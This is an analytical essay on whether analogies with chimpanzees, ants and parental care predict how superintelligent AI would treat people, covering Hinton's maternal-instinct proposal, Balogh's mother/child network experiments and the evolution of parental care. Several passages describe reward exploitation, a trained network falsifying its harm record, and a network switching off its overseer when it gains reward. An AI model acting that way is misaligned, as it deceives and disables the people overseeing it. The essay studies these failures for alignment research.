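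The intelligence and cultural explanations of human achievements are to some extent the same claim in different words. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) describes the standard view that general intelligence explains these achievements, and counts language and cumulative cultural learning as parts of that intelligence. The difference matters for predicting what a single clever machine could do by itself.

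However, an AI does not start where Alice did, because language models learn from an enormous share of what people have written down. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will be better than people both at using this knowledge and at coordinating with one another, though she adds that people also pick up habits and practical skills that no document contains. An AI that could do without this written knowledge would have an even shorter route to surpassing people. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go and overtook human players who had teachers and centuries of recorded games. He also cites Garry Kasparov's chess win against thousands of people who chose their moves together online, which suggests that people combine their thinking inefficiently.

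Most knowledge lacks the clear scoring that lets a Go program teach itself. Even so, culture is a much better objection to the claim about speed than to the claim about power. It removes the evidence that a slightly better brain alone can produce a vast gain in ability, but it gives no reason to doubt that many AI systems, which start with most of human knowledge and share what they learn, could become much more capable than people.

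### What people can understand that chimpanzees cannot

Magnus Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that humans gained their advantage over chimpanzees by going from zero to one, a step that nobody can take again. Humans acquired symbolic language and began to build on one another's technology, and chimpanzees do neither. A species can go from no physics to some physics only once. It can later predict the motion of the planets more accurately, but Vinding thinks such refinements will matter less than the original step.

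Vinding infers that people would not be as helpless beside a superintelligence as chimpanzees are beside people. Humans already have general concepts from physics, computer science, economics and game theory that apply to any agent. Vinding quotes Robin Hanson, who says that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought, not because the gap is so large. He also quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who considers a computer built around a star. Naam can calculate how much computing it could do in the star's lifetime and knows that the speed of light would delay its messages to other stars, whereas no chimpanzee has worked out anything comparable about humans.

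This disanalogy is important because people can discuss a smarter agent before it exists, decide whether to build it and plan how to test it. But they could know the limits on what an agent can do without knowing what it will do or being able to stop it. For example, Yudkowsky describes showing the design of an air conditioner to somebody from 1517. They would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature. Yet people in 1517 had language, technology and abstract thought, so they were on the same side of Vinding's divide as we are.

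Vinding adds an example of his own from chess, where Elo ratings predict how two players will score against each other. A beginner is rated around 300, and the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Vinding cites estimates that a perfect machine would be rated about 3600. The gap between the best human and perfect play would then be much smaller than the gap between a beginner and the best human, which he takes as evidence that people are not all bunched together at the bottom of the scale.

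He is right about the range, but a player 700 points behind can expect to score less than 2 per cent of the points. Carlsen understands chess as well as any human ever has, and he would still lose almost every game against an opponent that far ahead. A small lead on the scale can decide a contest, even when the loser fully understands what kind of opponent is winning.

### How people treat chimpanzees

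The 2025 post *Are We Their Chimps?* predicts that a sufficiently capable and knowledgeable AI would recognise humans as its precursors, somewhat as people identify with chimpanzees, and would form a shared identity with people through common memories. The AI would also want to preserve itself, so it would protect the humans it identified with.

One of the first replies was that "chimps don't have a lot of rights". The author pointed to Jane Goodall, who spent her life working on their behalf. The reader answered that exceptional intelligence was not why Goodall did this, and that top mathematicians do not consistently become conservationists. The author thought this was because people have limited attention and must choose what to care about, whereas a superintelligence could care about far more. Even if it could, that wouldn't determine what it cared about.

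Another reader said that most people would happily sacrifice chimpanzees' welfare, numbers and freedom for things they want more, and that this alone should make the comparison alarming. Others doubted that it would matter much whether an AI identified with humans, since plenty of people identify as human and still harm other humans, and an AI could value people while regarding them as entirely separate from itself.

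The record on chimpanzees partly supports both sides. A common estimate puts the wild population between 170,000 and 300,000, about the number of people born every day, though some newer surveys suggest more. The International Union for Conservation of Nature lists the species as endangered and its western subspecies as critically endangered, after that subspecies declined by around 80 per cent between 1990 and 2014. Hunting and disease killed some of the animals, and people cleared their forests for farms, mines and roads.

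People have also worked to protect apes. In 2015 the US National Institutes of Health stopped supporting biomedical experiments on chimpanzees, after decades in which researchers infected them with human diseases. Mountain gorillas, which have armed guards and their own vets, increased from about 620 in 1989 to more than 1,000 by 2018.

Transformer's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says Yudkowsky and Soares don't compellingly explain why humans keep monkeys around when eliminating them might serve our aims better. A reader replied that human activity has endangered more than half of all primate species, mostly as a side effect, because people have valued timber and farmland more than the monkeys that lived there. The reply supports a limited conclusion. A powerful AI would not need to hate people to do them great harm, just as chimpanzee numbers have fallen even though almost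 nobody wants chimpanzees to die out.

As a forecast, though, the claim about treatment assumes that an AI's priorities would resemble human ones. Chimpanzees suffer because people want land and meat, and are protected because some people are fond of them. A reader of *Are We Their Chimps?* objected that we will build superintelligent AI and have little reason to expect its psychology to reflect our own. If so, we can't predict how it would behave from how either loggers or Goodall treated chimpanzees.

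### Humans in the service of ants

Vincent Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* examines what it could mean for an AI to want to serve people if the gap in intelligence were enormous. Conitzer imagines that ants had somehow made humans do what ants want, as defined by the ants' own concepts, and he writes seven short memoirs by these humans. The ants' main problem is a disease. In the table, the parallels with AI follow his comments on each memoir.

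| What the humans do | What goes wrong for the ants | Parallel in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters | The humans never study disease, and colonies collapse | An AI that carries out only the tasks people think of |
| Seek the satisfaction of killing anteaters | The humans breed anteaters on farms and release them beside colonies | An AI that exploits its reward |
| Study the world in their free time but help only in the old ways | The humans identify the fungus that is killing the ants and do nothing about it | An AI trained to copy demonstrations |
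| Give information but never act | The humans cannot explain infection to an ant | An AI that only answers questions |
| Act on what they learn, but only in ways ants would recognise | The humans turn infected ants away but may not use an antifungal | An AI limited to actions people understand |
| Protect the ant hill as sacred and change anything else | The humans fill other planets with laboratories, and the ants can never leave Earth | An AI with a fixed list of things it must preserve |
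| Work out what ants would want if they understood everything | A council guesses, and sends some ants off at close to the speed of light | An AI that infers human preferences |

Conitzer says none of these is completely satisfactory. Restrictions that stop the humans from building anteater farms also stop them from curing the disease. The council avoids this problem, but an ant that understood relativity would no longer be much like an ant, so there may be no answer to what it would want. The council might end up simply maximising the ants' pleasure, which would be the council's own idea of what is good for them.

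Conitzer lists several weaknesses in his ant comparison, including that people would create the AI, whereas ants did not create humans. Vinding's objection also applies, since people, unlike ants, can ask what a spaceship is. Conitzer considers the possibility that humans could follow a superintelligence's explanations with enough effort and help, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of it. He suspects that many alignment researchers have a more modest AI in mind, such as one that far surpasses people in only some abilities, and he thinks their methods may work well for that. He uses the ants to warn about the most extreme gap between people and AI, and with a smaller gap, people might still be able to correct an AI that had misunderstood them.

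In all seven memoirs, the humans are trying to do what the ants made them want, and the ants' fate depends on the humans. The claim about power therefore holds whatever an AI's goals are, as long as the AI is much more capable than people, acts on its own initiative and can carry out its decisions. The claim about speed doesn't depend on the AI's goals either, but it needs evidence from AI research, because Christiano's argument and the history of culture leave the chimpanzee comparison with little value as evidence. Only the claim about treatment depends on what the AI wants. Most babies do well even though they are as dependent on their mothers as gorillas are on people.

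## The proposal that AI should care for people as a mother does

Geoffrey Hinton accepts that people will one day depend on AI as babies depend on their mothers, and he wants developers to make that dependence safe. At the Las Vegas conference in August 2025, he said that trying to keep people dominant is "not going to work" because systems much smarter than people will find ways around any restraint. *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent AI* (Egan) reports his warning that AI might control people as easily as an adult can bribe a three-year-old with candy. In Toronto in November 2026, Hinton compared human supervision of a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult, and added that the difference in intelligence could be much greater than that (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

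### From an exception to a plan

In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, Hinton gives the example of a baby controlling its mother as an exception to the rule that less intelligent things do not control more intelligent ones. At that time he asked only for basic research on whether people could stay in control. By the following summer he was telling developers to copy the relationship between mother and baby.

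Hinton also said in 2024 that evolution "had to put a lot of work into making that happen". He explained what he meant in an interview a year later, which Zhao (2025) summarises in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He said that babies survive because a mother cannot bear the sound of her baby crying, hormones reward her for nurturing it and, most importantly, she genuinely cares about it. Hinton does not explain why selection would lead one animal to make such sacrifices for another, which biologists attribute largely to shared genes.

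"Control" is a slightly misleading word for what a baby does. A baby cannot force its mother to do anything, and its crying works only because she already cares about it. Hinton is in effect proposing that people give up control and rely on being cared about. He told Zhao that "we are the babies", and that the leaders of technology companies would probably resist the idea. In 2024 he said that a mother and her baby do not differ much in intelligence, which makes them a weaker precedent for a superintelligence than he suggests in his later talks.

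The most important step in Hinton's argument is about what a caring AI would do once it could rewrite its own code. Most mothers would not switch off their maternal instinct, even though life might be easier without it, because they know their child would suffer. Hinton expects the AI to keep its care for the same reason. This is plausible for care in particular. People take drugs to suppress their appetite because they don't value the appetite for its own sake, but a mother who loves her child wants the child to be well, and removing her love would work against that. However, an AI that wanted something harmful would have the same kind of reason to keep wanting it. The argument doesn't show how to make an AI care in the first place, and if it is right, mistakes at that stage would be harder to undo.

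Hinton claims only that most caring AIs would keep the instinct. He told Zhao that if one of them went rogue, it would take other AI mothers to control it. He also thinks their care must be unconditional, as a mother wants the best for her child whatever its abilities. He wants AI mothers rather than AI assistants because you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother" (TechCentral.ie, 2026).

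Hinton doesn't claim to know how to build such a system. When someone asked him in November 2025 whether work on the idea had begun, he answered "Not really", according to Csaba Balogh's *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026). In April 2026 he told a Toronto audience that AIs must care more about people than about themselves, and called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reports that at the Starmus festival in Tenerife that October, he questioned whether developers could give AI a protective disposition that would survive its ability to change its own code.

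### Earlier proposals to grow a caring drive

AI safety researchers had already suggested studying parental care as a model for alignment. One proposal compared a mother's care with simpler drives such as hunger. A hungry animal needs little more than a signal that its blood sugar is low. A mother has to recognise her baby, keep track of it, protect it from danger and from itself, and work out what it needs without access to its thoughts. Natural selection produced all this by blind trial and error, so gradient descent might produce it too.

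The proposal's main reason for hope is that mothers' care stays reliable in new situations. Stray cats and dogs raise their young in cities, which are very different from the places where their ancestors evolved. Human mothers kept caring for their children through the arrival of farming, industry and computers, without selection having to adjust their brains each time. The suggested explanation is that babies need help in too many different situations for a fixed list of responses to work, so a simpler solution is a mother who wants her baby to do well and uses her intelligence to work out how to help. Similarly, a neural network trained to add many different numbers may learn a general method of addition because it cannot memorise every sum.

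Maternal care is a useful counterexample to the story about sweetness, in which people's desire for sweet things no longer brought them calories once they had sucralose. When vaccines became available, mothers took their children to be injected even though the needle made the children cry, which shows that the mothers wanted more than to stop the crying. But nobody has yet been able to rewrite their own motives at will, so human history cannot show whether care would survive that change.

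Parental care also fails in ways that would be disastrous in an AI. Severe illness or addiction can stop parents from caring for a child. When food is short, some animals abandon the weakest of their young, or all of them, and breed again later. The proposal is therefore to understand the drive to care and rebuild it without these features.

In the suggested experiment, an agent in a simulated world first earns reward for keeping itself alive. A slower, weaker "baby" agent appears beside it, and from then on the adult's reward depends entirely on how long the baby survives. If the adult seems to care, researchers change the surroundings to see whether it still does, look for the parts of the network responsible, and try to redirect them towards a different recipient. One conjecture in the proposal is that an adult that can have only one baby would never learn when to abandon it, since doing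 so would never increase its reward. Survival time is itself a proxy for care, because an adult that locked the baby in a safe box would score very well.

Another proposal explains why human care is less fragile than that of some birds. These birds may ignore a healthy chick if a single cue is missing, or feed a cuckoo that displays the right cues. A human mother responds to many cues, including her baby's smell, voice and smile, and no single one is essential. Love for the child may be the simplest idea that ties them together. Developers could likewise reward an AI for many different signs of human wellbeing. But adding more signs does not help much if they can all mislead in the same way, for example because people can pretend to be happy.

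One reader thought language models had made most of this unnecessary, because a developer could instruct a model to love all humans as a parent loves a child. A model trained on human writing does have the concept of parental love, an advantage evolution lacked, but understanding the concept does not guarantee that the model will care about people. Biologists understand genetic fitness, and that has not made them pursue it.

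### Care as a kind of intelligence

Hinton calls care an instinct, while the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*, calls it an undervalued form of intelligence. Parents, grandparents, babysitters and teachers have to understand what a child knows and wants, and judge when to guide and when to let go.

Gopnik distinguishes care from the social contract, in which independent people each give something up because everyone gains. A father gets no such gain from a helpless infant, but extends his own interests to include the infant's. If AI systems come to need nothing from people, a bargain with them will be hard to keep, so Hinton needs a relationship that doesn't depend on exchange.

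However, Gopnik casts people as the caregivers and AI as the child. She argues that parents have always faced the alignment problem, because they raise intelligent, independent beings who share many of their values but may change or reject some of them. Parents pass on what earlier generations learned while giving children a protected place to try something new. She thinks that if truly autonomous AI ever exists, people will have to care for it and help it form its own goals. She doubts that people should want robots that suppress their own goals and only pretend to share human ones.

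Her account also makes Hinton's proposal more demanding. People often want contradictory things, such as both to write a column and to keep scrolling through bad news, so an AI that cared about them would need good judgement about which wishes to serve. A good caregiver also tries to raise an adult who no longer needs care. Hinton seems to want something similar, since he wrote on one of his slides in April 2026 that AI should want people "to realize their full but rather limited potential".

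### Balogh's mother and child networks

Balogh's November 2026 paper is the most direct technical attempt at Hinton's proposal so far. Balogh also casts the AI as the child, reasoning that a machine has to learn care before it can give it. In a small world that Balogh built by hand, a "mother" network trains a "child" network and then leaves.

In this world, people sometimes ask for water, and the child has two steps in which to bring it. Missing the deadline is called a "lapse". The child can instead do its own task for a reward, or a faster version that gives a slightly larger reward but leaves no time to help. The water may be poisoned, and replacing it takes one step. If the child brings clean water to the right person, it receives thanks worth 3 points.

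Balogh first proves that if a learner's objective and inputs do not depend on what happens to the recipient, its training will be exactly the same whatever counts as harm. The harm labels do not appear in the objective, so changing them cannot change any training step. When Balogh reversed every label, the child's training was identical to the last bit. Without any measure of care, a child network caused an average of 0.354 lapses per step, with earlier steps weighted more heavily, when 0.0118 was unavoidable. It poisoned almost nobody, but only because it rarely gave anyone water.

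The theorem is close to a truism, but it rules out the hope that competence alone will produce kindness. It does not show that language models are indifferent, and Balogh notes that richer training might still produce care. People's writing and ratings contain many signals that depend on what happens to people.

### How the child's care limits its choices

During the child's upbringing, the mother checks each action it proposes. If the action is harmful, the child's attempt ends without reward and the mother's choice goes ahead instead. The child also learns to reproduce her judgements as a score for each action: 1 if it leads to no harm, 0.2 if it leads to a lapse and 0 if it leads to a poisoning.

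These scores have to account for later consequences. Suppose someone is waiting, the water is poisoned and two steps remain. If the child spends one step on its own task, nothing bad happens immediately, but it will then have to either poison the person or let them go thirsty. Its own task therefore scores 0.2, while replacing the water scores 1. In a test Balogh registered in advance, a version that learned only from immediate harm made this mistake in one run out of five.

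A veto then allows only actions that score at least 0.5. If there are none, it allows only those with the highest score. The child chooses whichever allowed action it prefers. Balogh uses a veto because a large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty for harm. With a penalty of 100 points, harm becomes worthwhile once the child's own task is worth more than 103 points, the penalty plus the 3 points of thanks. A veto works however large the reward is, so it is a fairly exact version of Hinton's demand that AI care more about people than about itself.

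The child uses 27 roles instead of learning a separate score for each person. The roles describe things like whether someone needs help, whether the water is clean, how much time is left and how an action relates to the person waiting. An early version that learned people's names failed in a quarter to a third of cases when it met someone new. With the 27 roles, scores learned with two people allowed no unsafe action in any of the worlds Balogh checked, which had up to 128 people. In another test, Balogh removed the mother and raised the reward for the child's own task from 2 to 60. Harm stayed at the unavoidable level in all five runs.

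Bad teaching can still corrupt the scores. If a fraction f of the child's later lessons come from a source that calls everything fine, the score for a lapse rises from 0.2 towards 0.2 × (1 − f) + f. This reaches 0.5 when f is 0.375, so the veto still works with up to about three bad lessons in eight. The risk is greater if the child can influence its own lessons. Balogh gave it a high-reward action that also falsified the record of what had happened. A child that learned from the record used this action on almost every step, and real harm rose to 22 times the unavoidable level while recorded harm was zero. A child that learned from people's actual condition did not use the action when it would hurt someone.

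### What happened in 486 episodes

In the last experiment, the child's internal workings kept changing after its upbringing. Balogh added another small world, in which the child answers requests by speaking and one word harms whoever hears it. Further training then pushed the network to represent harmful and harmless answers more alike. After each proposed update, a program checked whether the network could still make all the required judgements with a safety margin. If not, the program tried smaller updates, and if none passed, it kept the old network. In one run, it kept the old network after 72 of 120 proposed updates.

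Balogh then tested three networks trained this way in 486 episodes, which covered every starting point with a request waiting in worlds of two, three and four people. In the 270 episodes that involved speech, the networks answered every request without using the harmful word. In 54 of the 216 that involved water, the water was poisoned and only one step remained, so the networks let the person go thirsty, which was the lesser harm. No episode contained avoidable harm. A policy with no veto caused avoidable harm from 144 of the 162 starting points, but it earned about three times as much reward.

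These scores are perfect, but the test is very small. No episode lasts more than two actions, and Balogh supplied the list of harms, a correct model of what each action does and a complete set of roles. When Balogh let two people ask for water at once, the old roles allowed some unsafe actions because they covered only one request. A language model would also have to work out from ordinary speech who needs what. Balogh did not test whether the method works when the child is more capable than its mother, which is the case Hinton worries about.

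The paper also doesn't show that an AI would choose to keep its care. Its guarantees hold only if nothing can tamper with the veto or with the rule for accepting updates, and Balogh says there is no general result on whether the child would preserve them. In a related experiment, Balogh gave the child an action that switched its mother off during its upbringing, and calculated that the child would gain by using it whenever the thanks for helping were worth less than about 0.82 times the reward for its own task. With that reward set at 6, the child often switched her off in all five runs in which she stopped its mistakes. Hinton's mothers keep their instinct because they want their children to live, but Balogh's child has no comparable reason to keep its veto, which reduces the reward it could earn by about two-thirds.

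## Why natural selection makes parents care for their young

Biologists have to explain a mother's care, which Hinton takes for granted. A mother who feeds a baby goes short of food herself, runs extra risks and has her next baby later than she otherwise could. Selection removes most traits that reduce their owners' survival and reproduction this much.

### Hamilton's rule for a parent

Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, explained such sacrifices by counting copies of a gene instead of one animal's surviving young. Take a rare gene that makes its carriers help a relative. The help costs the carrier C offspring that it would otherwise have had, and lets the relative have B extra ones. The carrier would have passed the gene to half of its lost offspring, so helping loses C/2 copies. The relative carries the same gene with probability r, their relatedness,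 and passes it to half of its extra offspring, so helping gains r × B/2 copies. The gene becomes more common if the gain exceeds the loss, which means

r × B > C.

This is Hamilton's rule, under which selection favours an act that harms the helper when relatedness times the benefit to the recipient exceeds that harm. The rule also holds for genes that are no longer rare. A relative may then carry copies of the gene that don't come from shared descent, but everyone else carries such copies at the same rate, so helping those copies doesn't change the gene's share of the population.

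Suppose a mother spends so long nursing a sick daughter that she has one child fewer. Her relatedness to her daughter is ½. If the daughter has three extra children because the nursing saved her life, the benefit weighted by relatedness is ½ × 3 = 1.5. This is more than the one child the mother forgoes, so selection favours the nursing. If the daughter has only 1.5 extra children on average, the weighted benefit is ½ × 1.5 = 0.75, and selection favours mothers who have the other child instead.

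Hamilton concluded from this that creatures whose genes entirely fixed their behaviour would not die to save one other individual, but would die to save more than two brothers, four half-brothers or eight first cousins.

He also wrote that there is "nothing special about the parent-offspring relationship" except that it is close and lopsided. Full siblings are just as closely related, but parents do most of the caring because they can help a lot while giving up fairly little. A parent bird can keep a chick alive by bringing it caterpillars, but the chick's brother is a hungry nestling too and can't feed it.

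Some other relatives also help when they lose little by it. Long-tailed tits sometimes feed the chicks at another pair's nest, and *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* used a long-term study to measure all three quantities in Hamilton's rule. Helpers had fewer offspring of their own, but the extra relatives who survived more than made up for it. *Hamilton's rule and the causes of social evolution* (Bourke, 2014) brought together evidence for the rule from birds, mammals and social insects. The proof of the rule depends on some substantial assumptions. Hamilton's own version, for instance, assumed random mating and fairly slow selection.

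### Parental investment and the quarrel over weaning

Trivers (1972), in *Parental Investment and Sexual Selection*, defined parental investment as anything a parent does for one offspring that improves its chance of surviving and leaves the parent less able to invest in others. He measured the size of an investment only by what the other offspring lose, so a large investment doesn't necessarily do much good. A bird that flies at a fox to defend her nest may use hardly any energy, but she has invested heavily because she risks dying and losing every later brood.

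In his 1974 paper *Parent-Offspring Conflict*, Trivers considered how long a parent should keep caring for a child. A mother is equally related to all her children, so selection favours ending her care of one child once it harms the others more than it helps that child.

This is Hamilton's rule measured in grandchildren. In a population of steady size, a child grows up to have two children on average, so a mother who has one fewer child has two fewer grandchildren. Nursing the sick daughter was worthwhile when it added three grandchildren, but not when it added 1.5.

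A child, by contrast, is related to itself by 1 but to a full brother or sister by only ½. Selection therefore favours children who go on demanding care until the harm to their siblings is twice the benefit to themselves. If the siblings have a different father, relatedness is ¼ and the limit is four times the benefit.

In an invented example, each extra month of milk lowers a later sibling's chance of survival by 4 percentage points. It raises the nursing child's chance by 4 points at 18 months, 2 at 24 months and 1 at 30 months. Selection on mothers favours weaning at 18 months. Selection on children favours protesting until 24 months if the later siblings will be full siblings, and until 30 months if they will be half-siblings.

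Some of the best evidence for this conflict comes from the womb. Mouse embryos inherit a growth gene called *Igf2* from both parents, but nearly all their tissues use only the father's copy. When researchers disabled that copy, newborn pups weighed about 60 per cent of normal, while disabling the mother's copy made no difference. The biologist David Haig's explanation is that a female's later litters may have other fathers, so the current father's genes gain when the embryo takes more from her and lose little if her later young do worse.

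A baby's crying moves its mother, as Hinton says, but selection has also favoured mothers who stop providing care sooner than the baby would like. They stop even when mother and baby are both healthy and there is no other reason to.

### Parents who give no care, or stop giving it

Many animals never care for their young. *What Amphibians Can Teach Us About the Evolution of Parental Care* estimates that only 10 to 20 per cent of amphibian species do. In most of the others, the female lays her eggs in water, the male fertilises them, and both leave. *The evolution of parental care in insects* sampled more than 2,000 species, including whole groups with no known care, such as dragonflies and damselflies. Fathers do even less than mothers, and according to Trivers, the males of most species contribute nothing to their offspring's survival except sperm.

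Hamilton's rule explains why some parents don't care for their young. If a frog guarded her thousands of eggs in a large pond for weeks, she might save very few and would lose the chance to feed and breed again. She is as closely related to her offspring as a human mother is to her baby, but the benefit of guarding them is tiny.

Care can also disappear after it has evolved. In *The evolution of parental care diversity in amphibians*, Furness and Capellini (2019) compared more than 1,300 species and found that egg guarding, one of the simplest kinds of care, evolves and disappears faster than any other kind. More complex adaptations, such as giving birth to live young, rarely disappear. All mammal mothers make milk, which is also a complex adaptation, so Hinton's example may come from a group in which care is unusually hard to lose.

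Mammals do stop caring for their young, sometimes very early. A hooded seal nurses her pup for about four days and then leaves it for good. Other parents choose among their young. Giant pandas in captivity have twins about half the time, and a wild mother who has twins usually raises only one. Burying beetles rear their larvae on the body of a mouse or small bird, and if too many hatch for the food available, the parents eat some. Many hawks hatch one more chick than they can normally feed. Hamilton's *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* (1964) explained this as a bet that the season might be good.

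In extreme conditions, conflict between parents and offspring can lead to infanticide (Columbia University, 2011). Adults unrelated to an infant are often more dangerous to it than its parents are. Dieter Lukas and Elise Huchard reported in 2014 that males killed infants in 119 of the 260 mammal species they examined. The killers are typically newcomers who did not father the infants, and a mother who loses her infant usually becomes fertile again sooner.

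Human care is conditional too. The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson collected anthropologists' accounts of infanticide in traditional societies. In 21 of the 35 societies where the circumstances were recorded, parents killed newborns who were deformed or very ill. Other reasons included the birth of twins, a birth too soon after the previous one and no support from the father. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, young women killed newborns much more often than older women did. This fits Trivers's argument, because a young woman has more future children to lose by investing in a baby with poor prospects.

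Parents still gave up babies after societies stopped living by foraging. In the mid-19th century, parents in Milan left roughly a third of all newborns at the city's foundling hospital, where a great many died. Some of these parents were married couples who could not afford to keep the baby and hoped to collect it later. Most mothers kept caring for their children as industry arrived, but in Milan poverty and shame left many babies without that care.

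Reduced care is harder to interpret than abandonment. In 1992 Janet Mann published observations of seven pairs of premature twins and their mothers. By eight months, every mother was directing more positive behaviour towards the healthier twin. The sample is very small. Healthier babies probably also smile and respond more, so the mothers may have been reacting to that responsiveness without judging, even unconsciously, which twin was more likely to survive.

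### Hormones, brain circuits and infant cues

Hormones prepare a mother's brain to respond to cues from infants, so she can care for her young without knowing anything about relatedness.

Experiments on rats show the two parts separately. A female rat that has never had pups usually avoids them and may attack them. If researchers keep her with pups for about a week, she starts to crouch over them and carry them back to the nest. A rat that has just given birth does this straight away. In 1972 Joseph Terkel and Jay Rosenblatt connected the bloodstreams of new mothers and virgin females, and the virgins began caring for pups after about 15 hours instead of about a week. Something in the mothers' blood had sped up the change. Later research identified the main hormones involved, including oestrogen, prolactin and oxytocin.

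These hormones act partly on the medial preoptic area, a small region near the base of the brain. In 2014 Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified a group of cells there that produce a signalling molecule called galanin. Mice neglected pups after the researchers destroyed these cells. Virgin male mice normally attack pups, but they groomed the pups instead when the researchers activated the cells.

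Male mice also show how a brain can favour relatives without recognising them. In some laboratory strains, a male stops attacking pups about three weeks after he mates, which is how long a mouse pregnancy lasts. He then tolerates or cares for any pups he finds nearby, including a stranger's, though in the wild they would often be his own.

Sheep use a stricter test based on smell. A ewe learns her own lamb's smell within a couple of hours of giving birth and then butts other lambs away. If her lamb dies, shepherds sometimes dress an orphan in its skin so that she will adopt it.

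Hormones matter in people but are less decisive, since men, and women who have never given birth, can become devoted parents. Lee Gettler and colleagues followed several hundred young men in the Philippines and reported in 2011 that in those who became fathers, morning testosterone levels typically fell by about a quarter and evening levels by about a third. People also respond to what the ethologist Konrad Lorenz called the baby schema, which includes a large head, big eyes and round cheeks. In a 2009 brain-scanning study, Melanie Glocker and colleagues edited photographs of babies to exaggerate or reduce these features and showed them to women who had no children. The more babyish faces produced more activity in a reward area of the women's brains.

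So Hinton is right that hormones and crying are part of the explanation. But these mechanisms respond to signs that usually accompany a parent's own baby, and other things can produce the same signs.

### Cuckoos, adopted children and pets

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains that natural selection can favour helping even if an animal doesn't recognise its relatives, as long as the animals it helps are in fact relatives. For example, a bird that feeds every chick in its nest will nearly always be feeding its own. The r in Hamilton's rule can stand for any tendency of helpers to help others that carry the gene for helping, but in nature this tendency comes mostly from kinship.

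How carefully parents check that young are their own seems to depend on how often a simple rule would go wrong. Herring gulls accept strange chicks for the first two or three days after their own hatch, but drive them away by the end of the first week. Hamilton observed that this is about when chicks become able to wander into a neighbour's territory. Sooty terns, which nest on the ground, learn to recognise their young within four days. Noddies, which are terns that nest in trees, where chicks cannot wander, never learn to recognise theirs. Eggs cannot wander either, and herring gulls will sit on very crude models of them.

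Cuckoos exploit this kind of rule. A reed warbler with a young cuckoo in its nest has only one chick to feed, but the cuckoo needs as much food as a whole brood. Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble found in 1998 that the cuckoo's rapid begging call sounds like many hungry chicks. When they put a single blackbird or thrush chick, similar in size to a young cuckoo, in reed warbler nests, the foster parents brought it more food if a loudspeaker beside it played cuckoo calls.

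Some birds whose nests cuckoos lay in have evolved to throw out eggs that look wrong, but few reject cuckoo chicks. In 1993 Arnon Lotem suggested that this is because learning to recognize chicks is risky. A bird could learn from its first brood what its chicks should look like, but if the only chick in that brood was a cuckoo, the bird would reject its own chicks for the rest of its life. It could lose far more offspring this way than by occasionally raising a cuckoo, so accepting any chick may be the better strategy.

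Animals also misdirect care when no parasite is involved. Selection favoured simple rules that work well on average, so many long-tailed tit helpers feed unrelated chicks and gain nothing by it. *Biased escorts* notes that in many species where both parents care for the young, how much a male helps is unrelated to how many of them he fathered. According to a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, parents in crowded colonies can usually recognise their own offspring, but adults still sometimes adopt other young and have fewer descendants as a result.

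Emperor penguins puzzled Hamilton because those that lose a chick are eager to take over someone else's. He suggested that they might be physically worse off without a chick in the brood pouch. A later experiment supports a hormonal explanation. Emperor parents have to return to their chick after long fishing trips, and their prolactin stays high even when no chick is there to stimulate it, including after a chick dies. Frédéric Angelier and colleagues reported in 2006 that bereaved penguins stole fewer chicks when a drug had lowered their prolactin.

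People who adopt children respond to similar cues, though they also understand what they are doing and choose it. People often adopt within the family. The anthropologist Joan Silk found that adopters in many Pacific island societies mostly took in the children of close relatives, as Hamilton's rule would predict. But many couples elsewhere adopt unrelated children and love them as their own.

Pets are a more extreme case, since a dog cannot pass on any of its owner's genes. In 2015 Miho Nagasawa and colleagues reported that oxytocin, one of the hormones involved in a mother's bond with her baby, rose in the owners whose dogs gazed at them longest.

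Hamilton called it a "biological error" when a bird feeds the young of another species. The term makes sense if the standard is the number of gene copies, but it describes adopting an orphan poorly. Human care depends on cues and choice instead of a genetic test, which is very fortunate for orphans.

### A proxy that suits the child

Parental love therefore supports both the hope and the warning about AI. A mother's love usually serves her child well, even in new surroundings. But as a product of natural selection, it is a proxy goal, because she wants her child to do well, which has usually helped to spread her genes but doesn't always.

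One critic of the proposal to copy maternal care gave an example in which parents don't behave as selection would favour. If an accident at age two leaves a child unable to reproduce, the benefit in Hamilton's rule is zero unless the child later helps relatives have more children. Selection would favour a mother who gave up on this child and had another. But parents often spend decades caring for a severely disabled son or daughter, knowing that they will never have grandchildren through that child.

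The critic took this to mean that aligning AI is as hard as ever. In the critic's view, people admire a mother's love because they are human, and the process that produced it was selecting for something else. The proposal's author answered that the mother is still reliably aligned with the *child*, and that this was the part worth copying. A mother who cares for her baby regardless may also have evolved more easily than one who can first tell whether the baby will be fertile.

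That reply is right about what Hinton wants to copy. The critic accepted that the proposal was about the child, but still expected trouble building it. Training an AI on a simulated child might teach it a trick, like locking the baby in a safe box, instead of love. People can easily imagine an AI acquiring love all at once because love seems to them like a single simple idea.

Timing probably explains much of the apparent conflict between Daly and Wilson's societies and the story of the devoted parent. Parents who kill a baby usually do so soon after the birth, before they have spent much time caring for it. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy has argued that human mothers are selective at this early stage, and that close contact and breastfeeding then make it much harder to give the baby up. If so, a mother's circumstances strongly influence whether the bond forms, but once formed, the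 bond depends much less on the child's chances of later having children.

A mother's love is good for her child partly because it departs from what selection favours, which makes her an odd model for an AI developer to copy. A mother whose only goal was inclusive genetic fitness would withdraw her care from a child whenever another use of her time promised more descendants. Children are better off because selection produced a simpler goal, which happens to be close to what they would have asked for. By contrast, a developer who trains an AI to care about people starts with a target that is already good for them. If the AI ends up wanting something slightly different, the maternal example gives no reason to expect that difference to benefit people too.

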